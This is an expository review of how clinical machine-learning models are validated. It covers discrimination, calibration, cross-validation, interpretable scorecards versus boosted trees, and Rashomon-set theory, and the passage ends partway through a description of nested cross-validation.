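# Accuracy and interpretability in the validation of machine-learning models for medical diagnosis

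## What validating a diagnostic model involves

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that turns a patient's data into the probability of a disease (diagnosis) or of a later event such as a hospital admission (prognosis). Doctors have used simple ones for decades. The Alvarado score for appendicitis, for example, dates from 1986 (Bašković and Pogorelić, *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, 2026). It adds up points for symptoms, examination findings and blood results to a total between zero and ten, and a low total is a reason to hold off on a CT scan. Machine learning has since added flexible models, such as boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, which can fit almost any pattern in the data. Validating either kind of model means measuring how well its predictions hold for patients whose records its developers did not use to build it.

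### Two models for one task

Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, predicted who would go into hospital with heart failure, using the UK Biobank, a large British health database. One of their models fits on a card:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | under 50: 0; 50–59: 0.3; 60–69: 0.9; 70 or over: 1.6 |
| Sex | female: 0; male: 0.4 |
| Body mass index | under 25: 0; 25 to under 30: 0.5; 30 or over: 0.9 |
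| Systolic blood pressure | under 120: 0.1; 120–129: 0; 130–139: 0.1; 140 or over: 0.4 |
| Ejection fraction (share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out per beat) | under 50%: 1.9; 50% or over: 0 |
| Smoking | no: 0; yes: 1.1 |

A 72-year-old man who smokes and has a body mass index of 27, a blood pressure of 135 and an ejection fraction of 45% scores 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 1.9 + 1.1 = 5.6 points. The points are logarithms of the hazard, the rate at which such patients are admitted, so each point multiplies that rate by about 2.7. If he did not smoke, he would score 4.5 points and his rate would be about a third as high.

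A clinician can compare each row of the card with what she knows of the disease, and notice that blood pressure under 120 gets slightly more points than 125, which may be a real effect of frailty or may be noise. She can see that the card has no row for physical activity. Georgantas and Richiardi think adding one would probably shrink the smoking figure. To convert a total into a probability, she also needs the baseline risk over the period in question.

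The rival model was built with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, using the same patient data and up to 1,000 trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no splits that ends in a number. Boosting fits one small tree, fits a second to the errors that remain, adds a fraction of its output to the running total, and repeats this hundreds of times. Georgantas and Richiardi also made their card by boosting, but they allowed each tree only one split. One-split trees can be combined into a short table because all the splits on age can be added together into a single row. Trees with several splits can't be combined this way, since the effect of age in one branch may depend on blood pressure in the branch above. With the XGBoost model, a clinician can check the input data, the predicted risk, how that risk moves when she changes an input, and the model's performance on test patients,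 but she can't work through hundreds of trees and add up their outputs in her head.

### Ranking patients and getting their risks right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Suppose three patients with a disease received predicted risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four healthy patients received 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 12 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient at 0.9 outranks all four healthy ones, and the sick patients at 0.6 and 0.4 each outrank all but the healthy patient at 0.7. The model therefore orders 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, or 0.83.

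The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random sick patient a higher risk than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. The area equals the share of sick-healthy pairs that the model orders correctly. For events that occur over time, such as heart-failure admissions, researchers count pairs in much the same way and call the result the concordance index.

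Acting on a model's risk estimates requires a threshold, and sensitivity and specificity depend on where it is set. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whose estimated risk reaches the threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whose estimated risk stays below it. At a threshold of 0.5, the toy model catches two of the three sick patients (67%) and clears three of the four healthy ones (75%). At 0.25, it catches all three sick patients but clears only two of the healthy ones (50%).

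The guidance paper *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives results for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant before surgery. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. Surgeons often choose the more extensive operation when the estimated risk is above 10%. At that threshold, the model identified 414 of the 434 cancers, a sensitivity of 95%, and correctly classified 296 of the 460 benign tumours, a specificity of 64%. The 10% threshold reflects a value judgement that nine unnecessary extensive operations are acceptable for each woman with cancer who gets the right one.

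Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Dividing all seven risks in the toy example by ten keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.83. But the original risks added up to 3.2, close to the three patients who were really sick, and the new ones add up to 0.32. A doctor who treats anyone with a risk of at least 10% would treat nobody based on the new risks.

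ADNEX had a milder form of this fault. The 894 women had 23% more cancers than its predicted risks added up to. Van Calster and colleagues then re-estimated two numbers that shift and stretch all the risks together, which brought predictions closer to outcomes and left the ranking unchanged. Models can also overestimate risk. In *Clinical Scores and Machine Learning at Matched Variable Domains in Acute Appendicitis*, Celik, Pehlivan and colleagues (2026) fitted models to data from 761 emergency patients in Istanbul. One model's average predicted risk of appendicitis was 26.3%, when 23.4% of the patients had it, most likely because the researchers had given extra weight to the rarer, sick patients during fitting. This error doesn't affect a rule based only on the order of patients, but it matters when a doctor tells a patient their risk.

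Validation also involves checking whether using the model leads to better decisions. One measure is net benefit, the share of patients who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives, where the weight depends on the threshold (one ninth at 10%). At this threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 414/894 − 1/9 × 164/894, or 0.44, compared with 0.43 for extensive surgery for every woman without a model. The gain from using ADNEX, which has an AUC of 0.91, is therefore equivalent to between one and two extra cancers properly treated per 100 women, a good deal less than one might expect from the AUC alone.

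### Testing on new patients

In a held-out split, developers set part of the data aside before they begin, build the model on the rest, and test the finished model once on the part they set aside. Many projects split the data into three: a training set for fitting, a validation set for choosing among settings, and a test set for the final measurement. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, gives 70%, 20% and 10% as typical shares. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer point out in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) that the name "validation set" is misleading, because developers use the set to make choices during development. They also insist on splitting by patient when the model is meant for new patients. If one person contributes scans of both eyes, both scans go on the same side of the split.

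In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the patients into k parts and hold out each part in turn for testing. Celik and colleagues used ten parts of about 76 patients each, with a similar share of appendicitis in every part. They fitted a model on nine parts, predicted risks for the patients in the tenth, and repeated this until they had held out every part once. This gave each of the 761 patients one prediction from a model fitted without them, and the researchers calculated the AUC from those predictions. In each round, developers must use only the training parts for everything they learn from the data, including the averages they use to fill in missing values and the choice of which blood tests to keep. Afterwards they usually fit one final model to all the patients.

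Both procedures are internal validation, because the test patients come from the same source as the training patients. External validation uses patients from another hospital, region or period. Testers apply the unchanged model to the new records and compare its predictions with outcomes. ADNEX was developed on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women described above joined a separate study between 2015 and 2019. Researchers use the term differently. Van Calster and colleagues count a later time period as external. Celik and colleagues also built models on patients seen before 2024 and tested them on later patients at the same hospital, but they describe their work as lacking external validation.

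### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

An interpretable model is one whose whole computation a person can follow, such as a short scorecard, a small decision tree, or a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per patient feature. The heart-failure card is a generalized additive model whose curves are step functions. A black box is a model whose computation is too complicated or too secret for a person to follow, so even a five-line formula is a black box if a company refuses to publish it.

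A post hoc explanation uses a second method to account for a black box's prediction after the prediction is made. For images, it is often a heat map of the regions that most affected the output. For patient records, it is often a list of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the patient's features. Suppose a model's average risk is 10%, and it gives 20% when only the patient's fever is taken into account, 30% when only the tenderness is, and 60% with both. Adding fever raises the risk by 10 points if it comes first and by 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. Tenderness raises the risk by 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The method is attractive because the two values add up to the full rise from 10% to 60%. But a doctor who reads "fever 20, tenderness 30" cannot tell that the two together raise the risk by far more than the sum of their separate effects,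 because many different models would produce the same list.

The heart-failure card has no such loss, because the explanation is the model itself. Some methods fall in between. *SHAPoint* (2025) starts with boosted trees, approximates their Shapley values with tiny one-feature trees, and turns those into a scorecard. The scorecard is an interpretable model, because anyone can follow its calculations. But it is a different model from the boosted trees, so it needs its own validation.

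The vocabulary in this literature is loose. In *A Responsible Framework for Assessing, Selecting, and Explaining Machine Learning Models*, Yang, Liao and colleagues (2025) use "interpretability" for how easily a person can understand how a model makes its predictions, and "explainability" for insight into its outputs. They class a random forest as "semi-interpretable". Where a study draws the line between interpretable and uninterpretable models affects how it groups them for comparison.

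"Understood by clinicians" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a doctor can follow the whole model, as with the card, or that she can follow one prediction, which a list of contributions may help with even if the model as a whole stays opaque. It can also mean that she can spot an error, which neither of the others guarantees. At the cut-off recommended for deciding not to scan for appendicitis, the Alvarado score missed 57 of the 178 cases that Celik and colleagues confirmed, a sensitivity of 68%, compared with a pooled 99% in earlier studies. Of those 57 patients, 33 had no pain or tenderness in the lower right abdomen and no history of the pain moving there. Four of the ten points depend on such signs, so a doctor who can read the score can see why a patient who arrives early, with vague pain, will score too low. The other problem is that the cut-off came from patients whom doctors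 already suspected of having appendicitis, and she cannot see this from the card.

### The claim that accuracy costs interpretability

Many researchers believe that the most accurate models are flexible ones that nobody can follow, so a hospital that insists on an interpretable model must accept more wrong answers. This idea owes much to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, and recent work still starts from it. *SHAPoint* credits boosted trees with dramatic gains in accuracy and describes point scores as compact and readable. Yang and colleagues write that ensembles can predict strongly but may be less directly interpretable, although simple models did about as well in their own data on heart attacks and strokes.

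The value of the claim depends on the accuracy gap, the difference in validated performance between the best flexible model and the best interpretable model on the same task. For heart failure, Georgantas and Richiardi measured a concordance index of 0.807 for the boosted trees and 0.797 for the card. The trees correctly ordered about one more pair of patients out of every 100 comparable pairs. Each figure varied by about 0.04 across 50 random splits of the data, so a gap of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from no difference.

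For patients, the gap in accuracy can mean scans, operations and missed disease. Celik and colleagues put mortality from appendicitis at under 0.1% in uncomplicated cases and about 5% once the appendix has perforated, while a false alarm can mean a needless operation. They reset the thresholds of every method to catch at least 97% of cases in the training data. A random forest that used symptoms, examination and blood tests would then have spared 319 of the 761 patients a CT scan and missed six cases. Of three scorecards, the one that avoided the most scans would have spared 221 patients and missed two cases. The two methods ended up at slightly different sensitivities, so the counts are only roughly comparable. If differences of this size are real and common, a hospital that insists on a readable scorecard exposes its patients to more radiation and delay. If they come mostly from the way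 researchers run the comparison, a hospital that chooses the black box gives up its doctors' best chance of noticing a patient whom the model does not fit, with no benefit in return.

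## Theory: when a simple model can match a flexible one

### Breiman's two cultures and the Occam dilemma

The best-known argument that accuracy and simplicity conflict comes from Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*. Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. He estimated that 98% assumed a particular kind of formula, such as a linear or logistic regression, had produced the data, and drew conclusions from its fitted coefficients. The other 2% treated the process that produced the data as unknown, looked for any procedure that predicted well, and judged it on cases held back for testing. Breiman sided with the 2%, partly because the usual checks of a formula's fit were weak. In his own simulation, they did not reject a straight-line formula until the true relationship was extremely curved.

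He then graded the new procedures. A single decision tree earned an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest grows 50 or 100 trees on slightly altered versions of the data and lets them vote, and it earned an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he concluded. He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler is better. These are some of the error rates behind the grades:

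| Task | Cases | Features | Error, single tree | Error, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 9 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Type of glass | 214 | 9 | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 9,298 | 256 | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The forest was more accurate every time, but by only 1 point on diabetes, compared with 11 on digits. The single trees all came from CART, a 1984 program that Breiman co-authored, which picks one split at a time and doesn't revise earlier splits.

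Breiman's hepatitis example is closer to a clinical decision. Of 155 patients, 32 died, so predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression on 19 features reduced this to 17.4%, and a random forest reduced it to 12.3%. Breiman then used the forest to identify the features that mattered and found two that carried nearly the same information. A forest given only one of them had an error of 14.3%, which he took as proof of how much a forest can reveal about data. A forest with a single input is also a curve that a doctor can read from a graph. This curve closes about three fifths of the gap between the regression and the full forest, and the remaining difference is about three patients. The comparison somewhat favors the curve, because Breiman chose the feature after running forests on the same patients.

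In the same article, Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, a point that later authors used against the Occam dilemma. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30 for a regression, and many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the best. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Breiman took this as a reason to distrust the larger culture, since a statistician can't claim that a well-fitting formula describes how nature works when thousands of others fit as well.

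### The Rashomon set

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, drew a different conclusion: if there are very many good models, some of them are probably simple. To make this precise, let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to seven levels deep. Let L(f) be the training loss of a model f, for example the share of training patients it misclassifies, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest loss. For a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

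R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

If the best tree misclassifies 20% of the training patients and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the model class F.

A thought experiment in the paper shows why the ratio matters. Suppose F contains 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. Drawing 526 models at random gives a better than 99% chance of getting at least one good one. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156 draws. So a small class can contain a nearly optimal model by chance, provided good models are common enough. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that the example is artificial, because nobody picks a class of interpretable models at random. Their main theorem relies on closeness between models instead.

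### From many good models to a simple one

The argument concerns a flexible class of models and a simple class inside it. In one of the paper's examples, the flexible class contains all linear models, and the simple class contains scorecards with a few whole-number weights. The distance between two models measures how much their outputs differ across patients, and a ball of radius δ around a model contains every model within distance δ of it.

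1. Assume that the loss is smooth, so that two models at distance δ have losses that differ by at most K × δ, for some constant K.
2. Take a flexible model whose loss is below the limit L(f*) + θ by at least K × δ. Every model in the ball around it is then also under the limit, so the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set.
3. Assume that the simple class approximates the good models, meaning that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ.
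4. The model at the centre of the ball therefore has a simple neighbour. That neighbour is in the ball, so it is in the Rashomon set, and its loss is within θ of the best.
5. If several balls fit into the set without overlapping, each contains a simple model of its own. A larger set has room for more balls and so guarantees more simple models.

If K = 1, δ = 0.02 and the best flexible model has a loss of 0.20, some simple model has a loss of at most 0.22.

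This concerns training loss, but simple models also have an advantage with new patients, because a developer choosing from a small class of models is less likely to find one that fits by accident. If a scorecard is chosen from a million possible ones using data from 10,000 patients, the standard bound puts its error on new patients at most about 3 percentage points above its training error in 95% of samples. With 155 patients, as in the hepatitis data, the bound rises to 23 points, which is too loose to be useful.

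The argument depends mostly on step 3. Suppose that a disease is likely only when fever and tenderness occur together, and that neither means much alone. Every good model must then capture the combination. A two-level decision tree would be close to one of these models, but a scorecard that adds separate points for each sign may not be. Whether a simple model can match a flexible one therefore depends on the kind of simple model as well as on the disease. Semenova, Rudin and Parr concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, given the wide variety of methods and data. The set of models that matters, those that do nearly as well as possible on all future patients, can't be computed.

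### Evidence from 52 data sets

To test this on real data, they used 52 data sets from a public repository, 38 for predicting a category and 14 for predicting a number. For each, they fitted a series of increasingly large model classes, either decision trees from one to seven levels deep or polynomials of rising degree, and plotted the lowest training error in each class against its Rashomon ratio. All 52 plots showed the same Γ-shaped curve or part of it. Among the smaller classes, the error fell as the classes grew, while the ratio stayed about the same or rose. Among the larger ones, the error barely changed and the ratio fell sharply, because each larger class added huge numbers of models but hardly any better ones. The corner of the Γ is often a good place to stop adding complexity.

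For the classification data, they set θ at 5 percentage points. The shape was similar with smaller margins, but 5 points is a lot in medicine. Among the 761 emergency patients in the Istanbul appendicitis study, it would mean 38 more wrong diagnoses. A model in a Rashomon set this wide can therefore be clearly worse for patients than the best model.

The experiments also suggested a quick way to guess whether a readable model is worth looking for, which is to run several methods and compare their scores. Semenova, Rudin and Parr ran logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines (which separate classes by a boundary that can be curved) on the 38 classification sets. Whenever the Rashomon ratio was large, all five methods scored within about 5 points of one another and generalized well to test data. Even the large ratios were around 10⁻³⁹, because the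 number of possible seven-level trees is enormous. On some data sets, the methods scored alike although the measured ratio was small, so similar scores are only a hint that the ratio is large. But if logistic regression is one of the methods with similar scores, the developer already has a fairly simple candidate.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give an example from lending. Seven methods for predicting loan default had average AUCs between 0.757 and 0.806, and an interpretable two-layer additive model had the highest. Most of the differences were no larger than the variation between test folds.

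### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that large Rashomon sets should be common because of noise, meaning that the outcome is partly random even when all the patient's data are known.

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients, and chance then reverses the outcome of 20% of all patients. The model is now wrong about 26%, made up of 8% that it had wrong and chance left unchanged, and 18% that it had right and chance reversed. The variance of its errors, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The gap between training error and error on new patients tends to grow with the square root of this variance, so it could be nearly 50% larger. Noise therefore makes training error a worse guide to error on new patients, especially for classes that contain many models.

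Developers notice this in cross-validation and choose a simpler model class. Semenova, Chen and colleagues simulated the process by adding noise to four real data sets. As noise increased, the gap between training and validation results widened for trees of any fixed depth, and cross-validation selected shallower trees. The best number of trees in a boosted model also fell.

The simpler class then has a larger Rashomon ratio. Ten yes/no features allow 40 trees with one level of splits (ten features times four ways of labelling the two leaves) and 12,960 with two levels. Most of the extra trees include splits on unhelpful features, so the total grows faster than the number of good trees. The researchers proved that simpler decision trees have a larger ratio under certain assumptions, and across 19 data sets they found that the ratio fell as trees or linear models became more complex. When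 a large share of the models in a class are good, the ball argument suggests that even simpler good ones exist.

This argument weakens as the number of patients grows. The formula for the gap divides the variance by the number of patients, so doubling the data offsets a doubling of the variance. Noise that rules out a complicated model for a hospital with 700 records may not rule it out for a national registry with seven million. With the larger sample, a flexible model can pick up weak patterns that noise would have hidden in the smaller one, although it still can't predict the part of the outcome that is pure chance.

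Predicting admission for heart failure is a noisy task. Two men of the same age, weight and blood pressure can have different outcomes because one catches pneumonia or stops taking his tablets. A model given the same inputs for both men must assign them the same risk, however many trees it contains. Rudin and colleagues put hospital readmission and mortality among the noisy tasks. The near-tie that Georgantas and Richiardi found between their scorecard and boosted trees is consistent with a noisy task.

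Finding a lesion on a scan is usually different. If the lesion is visible, the pixels nearly determine the right answer. But the rule linking pixels to answer is very complicated, because a lesion can appear anywhere, at any size and against any background. A scorecard with points for each pixel would not work. A neural network can keep improving as it learns finer distinctions, because almost every label agrees with a correct distinction. Breiman's table has the same contrast, with a gap of 11 points for digit images and 1 point for diabetes.

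The rule has exceptions in both directions. On the glass data, the forest had a 22% error rate but still beat the tree by 8 points, perhaps because 214 samples in six classes were too few for a single tree. In the other direction, Rudin and colleagues point out that nearly every method does well on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with very little noise, because the classes lie far apart.

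They also use the noise argument to explain why imitating a finished black box is harder than modelling patients' outcomes. A black box's outputs contain no noise because it always gives the same answer for the same input, and few simple models can closely reproduce such a complicated function. A scorecard that approximates boosted trees, like those made with SHAPoint, may therefore predict patients' outcomes about as well as the trees do, even if it fails to match the trees' outputs.

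Semenova, Chen and colleagues say that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets is supported mostly by experiments and lacks tight theoretical bounds. In their work on classification, they also measure only whether predictions are right or wrong. Doctors often need a probability, and two models with the same error rate can differ considerably in calibration.

### Finding the model and understanding it

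A good simple model can be hard to find even when it is proven to exist. Semenova, Rudin and Parr note in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022) that finding the best small tree or whole-number scorecard is generally NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Training a boosted model is easier, so a developer who spends an afternoon on each may get a less accurate simple model because the search missed a better one, rather than because the disease requires a more complex model.

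Better software has made it easier to find accurate simple models for patient records of moderate size. Rudin and colleagues describe a program that found a seven-leaf tree for the loan data in 8.1 seconds, with about 72% accuracy, comparable to boosted trees and a neural network. Other programs list every good sparse tree, or map out the good scorecards and generalized additive models, usually within minutes. CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different subsamples. Comparisons that use CART as the interpretable model, as Breiman's did, therefore tend to exaggerate the accuracy gap between simple and flexible models.

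It is also unclear whether the simple model would help a clinician. A scorecard with six rows is little help if two of them are ratios of laboratory values that doctors have no feel for. In their theorems about randomly drawn classes, Semenova, Rudin and Parr call a class simpler if it contains fewer models, so 526 neural networks picked at random from a larger collection count as a simple class. To get an interpretable model, the developer has to choose a simple class that doctors can follow, such as short scorecards with familiar features, and the approximation assumption has to hold for that class.

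Large Rashomon sets also make it harder to learn from a model. Scorecards that predict equally well may rely on different features, just as imaging networks with equal test scores can disagree about individual patients. In the loan data, logistic regression relied most on how much of their available credit people were using, while the additive model hardly used that feature. A doctor who reads one scorecard may mistake its weights for facts about the disease. Rudin and colleagues see an opportunity in having many good models, because a doctor can look through them and choose one that agrees with medical knowledge. This helps when the knowledge is right, but if it is wrong, the doctor can pick a model that confirms the mistake and won't be able to detect it from the accuracy figures.

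The same medical image can be used for tasks with little noise or a lot of it. Whether a mammogram shows a mass today has a nearly fixed answer, but whether the woman will develop cancer in the next five years depends partly on chance. Rudin told AIhub that her group, working with radiologists, had found that a certain asymmetry between a woman's breasts gives warning of cancer years ahead. This is the kind of simple predictor one would hope for in a noisy task. But noise alone doesn't make a scorecard work directly on pixels. Someone first has to turn the image into a few meaningful measurements, and doing that reliably may itself require a neural network. Labels can also be noisy when the image is clear, for instance if they record one radiologist's opinion and another would have disagreed.

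### Rudin's 2025 restatement and its critics

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and co-author of the theory, applied it to Breiman in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). She argues that his two observations can't both hold in general, because where many good models exist, some will be simple. In her view, he saw a conflict because he compared the wrong simple models, linear formulas and CART trees. A generalized additive model can let risk level off with age, but a linear formula must make it rise or fall in a straight line, which she considers inappropriate for any health care model she knows of. She grants that Breiman lacked the computers to search for better trees.

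Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac, raised a similar objection in his comment on Breiman's 2001 article. He reported that his scorecards performed the same on test data with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics, and that an expanded version slightly beat a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin argues that it is the norm for noisy data in tables, and she therefore recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

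She also draws on her own work for New York City's power grid, where her team predicted manhole fires and explosions from old, messy records. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. But the engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate. INFORMS (2026), the operations research society, reported that she told the same story at its analytics conference that April. Her argument here, unlike the theorem, is that a readable model can end up more accurate because it helps people find mistakes. A comparison on a fixed data set would miss this benefit.

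Some of Rudin's claims go further than the mathematics. She writes that neural networks have made no dent in many noisy problems because they can't. The theorem only shows that a simple model will do nearly as well *if* the good models have simple neighbours, and it doesn't show how often that is true of patient records. It also doesn't rule out a small advantage for the flexible model, since θ is a margin the researcher chooses.

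Published criticism is sparse. Hatwell, in *Revisiting the Rashomon Set Argument*, a post on the blog XAI Today, finds the argument compelling but says that the strongest evidence is empirical and that a formal proof "remains elusive". That is fair for the general claim, although the conditional theorem has been proved. Rudin told AIhub that her students are trying to prove that simpler models exist under different kinds of noise. Hatwell also objects that the methods work only for sparse decision trees and can't enumerate linear models with continuous features. This is too strict, because Semenova, Rudin and Parr give an exact formula for the volume of the Rashomon set for ridge regression, a common kind of linear model, and Semenova, Chen and colleagues list the different sets of predictions that good linear classifiers can make.

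## Statistics: how held-out splits and cross-validation measure the accuracy gap

The theory gives conditions under which a readable model should nearly match a flexible one, but we have to measure whether it does for a particular disease. The disputed gaps are often 0.01 or 0.02, such as the 0.01 between the heart-failure card and the boosted trees, and chance alone can change a test score by more than that.

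### What one held-out split can detect

Suppose a model is right about 85% of all future patients, and its developers test it on 200 of them. The share it gets right will depend on which 200 patients happen to be in the test set. The typical size of this chance variation is the standard error,

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.025,

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test patients. About 95% of such tests land within two standard errors of the truth, so the developers could easily report anything from 80% to 90%. With 1,000 test patients the standard error is 0.011, and with 10,000 it is 0.004.

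The size of the rarer patient group limits how precisely a test set can estimate the AUC. If 40 of the 200 test patients are sick and the true AUC is 0.85, the usual approximation gives a standard error of 0.040. Adding another 1,000 healthy patients lowers this only to 0.038, because there are still just 40 sick patients.

Comparing two models is easier if both make predictions for the same patients. An unusually difficult group lowers both scores, and the difference between them moves less. Only the patients whom one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose that they make up 10% of all patients. A true gap of 0.01 then means that the trees alone are right about 5.5% of patients and the scorecard alone about 4.5%. If d is the share of such patients and g is the gap, the test set needs about

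7.85 × (d − g²)/g²

patients. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The last column below applies when researchers test the scorecard on one group and the trees on another, and the scorecard is 85% accurate.

| True gap in accuracy | Same patients, models differ on 5% | Same patients, models differ on 10% | Separate groups (patients per model) |
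|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,900 | 7,800 | 19,500 |
| 0.02 | 970 | 1,950 | 4,700 |

Many hospital studies are far smaller. A 20% held-out split of the 761 Istanbul appendicitis patients would contain 152 people, so an accuracy gap of 0.02 would mean that one model diagnosed about three more patients correctly than the other.

Baygin and colleagues constructed an example to show how misleading a single split can be. The data set has 120 patients, 20 of whom are sick. They made 20 random splits, each holding out 18 patients, and used a logistic regression with the same settings every time. Accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. One of the splits that reached 94.4% had a single sick patient in the test set, so its sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%.

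When they repeated five-fold cross-validation 20 times instead, the standard deviation fell to 1.2 points. This figure measures only how much the result depends on how the same 120 patients are divided. By the formula above, an accuracy of 88% would typically shift by about 3 points if the hospital had recruited a different 120 patients. Repetition can't reduce this part of the error, because it adds no patients.

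### What cross-validation estimates

It is less obvious which model a cross-validation score applies to, because developers test the models from each round but then use a final model fitted to all the patients.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, separate two things that the score might estimate. One is the error of the particular model that the developers fitted to their data and intend to use. The other is the average error that the same fitting procedure would have across many training sets of the same size from the same population. They proved that for ordinary least-squares regression, cross-validation is a better estimate of the average. The main steps are short:

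1. Least squares splits the outcomes into fitted coefficients and residuals, the part that the coefficients leave unexplained. If the noise follows a normal distribution with constant variance, the two are statistically independent for a given set of patient features.
2. The model's error on future patients depends only on its coefficients.
3. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals.
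4. The score therefore says nothing about whether this particular fit turned out better or worse than usual.

If a second group of patients had the same features but different outcomes, their cross-validation score would be just as good a guide to the first model's error. The theorem covers only this kind of regression. In simulations, Bates and colleagues found a weak correlation between the score and the particular model's error, both for logistic regression and for regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

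The average is often the right measure of the accuracy gap, because a researcher who asks whether boosting beats scorecards on records like these is comparing procedures. A hospital about to install one scorecard needs to know how accurate that particular scorecard is, which requires testing it on patients whose data were not used to build it.

Cross-validation also tests models fitted to slightly fewer patients than the final model. In one simulation with 200 observations, ten-fold cross-validation estimated the error at 26.7%, while models fitted to all 200 had an average error of 25.6%. If boosted trees improve more than a scorecard when the last tenth of the patients is added, cross-validation will slightly understate the accuracy gap between them.

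### Why fold scores are not independent

In cross-validation, patients' errors depend on one another, and so do the scores of the folds, but developers commonly treat one or the other as independent when they calculate a margin of error for the overall score. One model predicts for all the patients in a fold, so a bad fit affects all of them. The models for different folds also share training data. In five-fold cross-validation, any two models share three quarters of their training patients, and each patient who tests one model helps to train the other four.

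Bates and colleagues write out the consequence, following Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*. Let a₁ be the variance of the error on one patient, a₂ the covariance between the errors on two patients in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance for two patients in different folds. With n patients and K folds, the variance of the cross-validation score is

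a₁/n + a₂ × (n/K − 1)/n + a₃ × (n − n/K)/n.

The usual formula keeps only the first term, a₁/n. With 200 patients and a correlation of 0.01 between the errors on any two of them, the true variance is about three times a₁/n, so the usual margin of error should be about 1.7 times as wide. This small correlation has a large effect because it applies to all 19,900 pairs of patients.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula using only the results of one cross-validation can estimate the variance of the accuracy score without bias for all kinds of data. This is because the folds can all be wrong in the same direction. If a hospital happens to have recruited patients who are easy to classify, every fold scores too high, and the spread between the scores doesn't show the error.

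Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. The usual intervals for the true error should have missed it 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. They also performed poorly in a less extreme case, ordinary regression with 20 features, until there were about 400 observations.

Their remedy is to measure the uncertainty directly. They set one fold aside, run cross-validation on the rest, and compare the result with the error on the fold they set aside. They repeat this over many random divisions and subtract the chance variation of the held-out folds to estimate how far cross-validation tends to be from the true error. In simulations, the new intervals contained the true error about as often as intended in most settings. A single 80/20 split gave intervals about 2.2 times as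 wide as the usual cross-validation intervals, so the corrected cross-validation was generally more precise for small data sets.

### What nested cross-validation adds

Bates and colleagues call their method nested cross-validation, but the term usually refers to a procedure for a different problem. Developers often use cross-validation to choose settings, such as the number and depth of the trees, and then report the best score. That score is partly luck, because the winning setting was chosen partly for how well it happened to suit those folds.

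Reporting only the best-scoring setting for each model can distort the accuracy gap, because flexible models usually have more settings to try. Suppose that trees and a scorecard both have a true AUC of 0.84 whatever their settings, and that each measured score has a standard error of 0.013. If the errors were independent, the best of 20 settings for the trees would score about 0.864 on average, and the best of four settings for the scorecard about 0.853. The trees would seem to be ahead by 0.011 although there is no difference. In practice the effect is smaller, because the settings are tested on the same patients and so have similar errors, but it still favours the model with more settings tried.

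Nested cross-validation, in the usual sense, separates choosing from measuring:

1. Hold out one fold, called the outer fold.
2. Run a complete cross-validation on the remaining patients to choose the settings, the features and any threshold.
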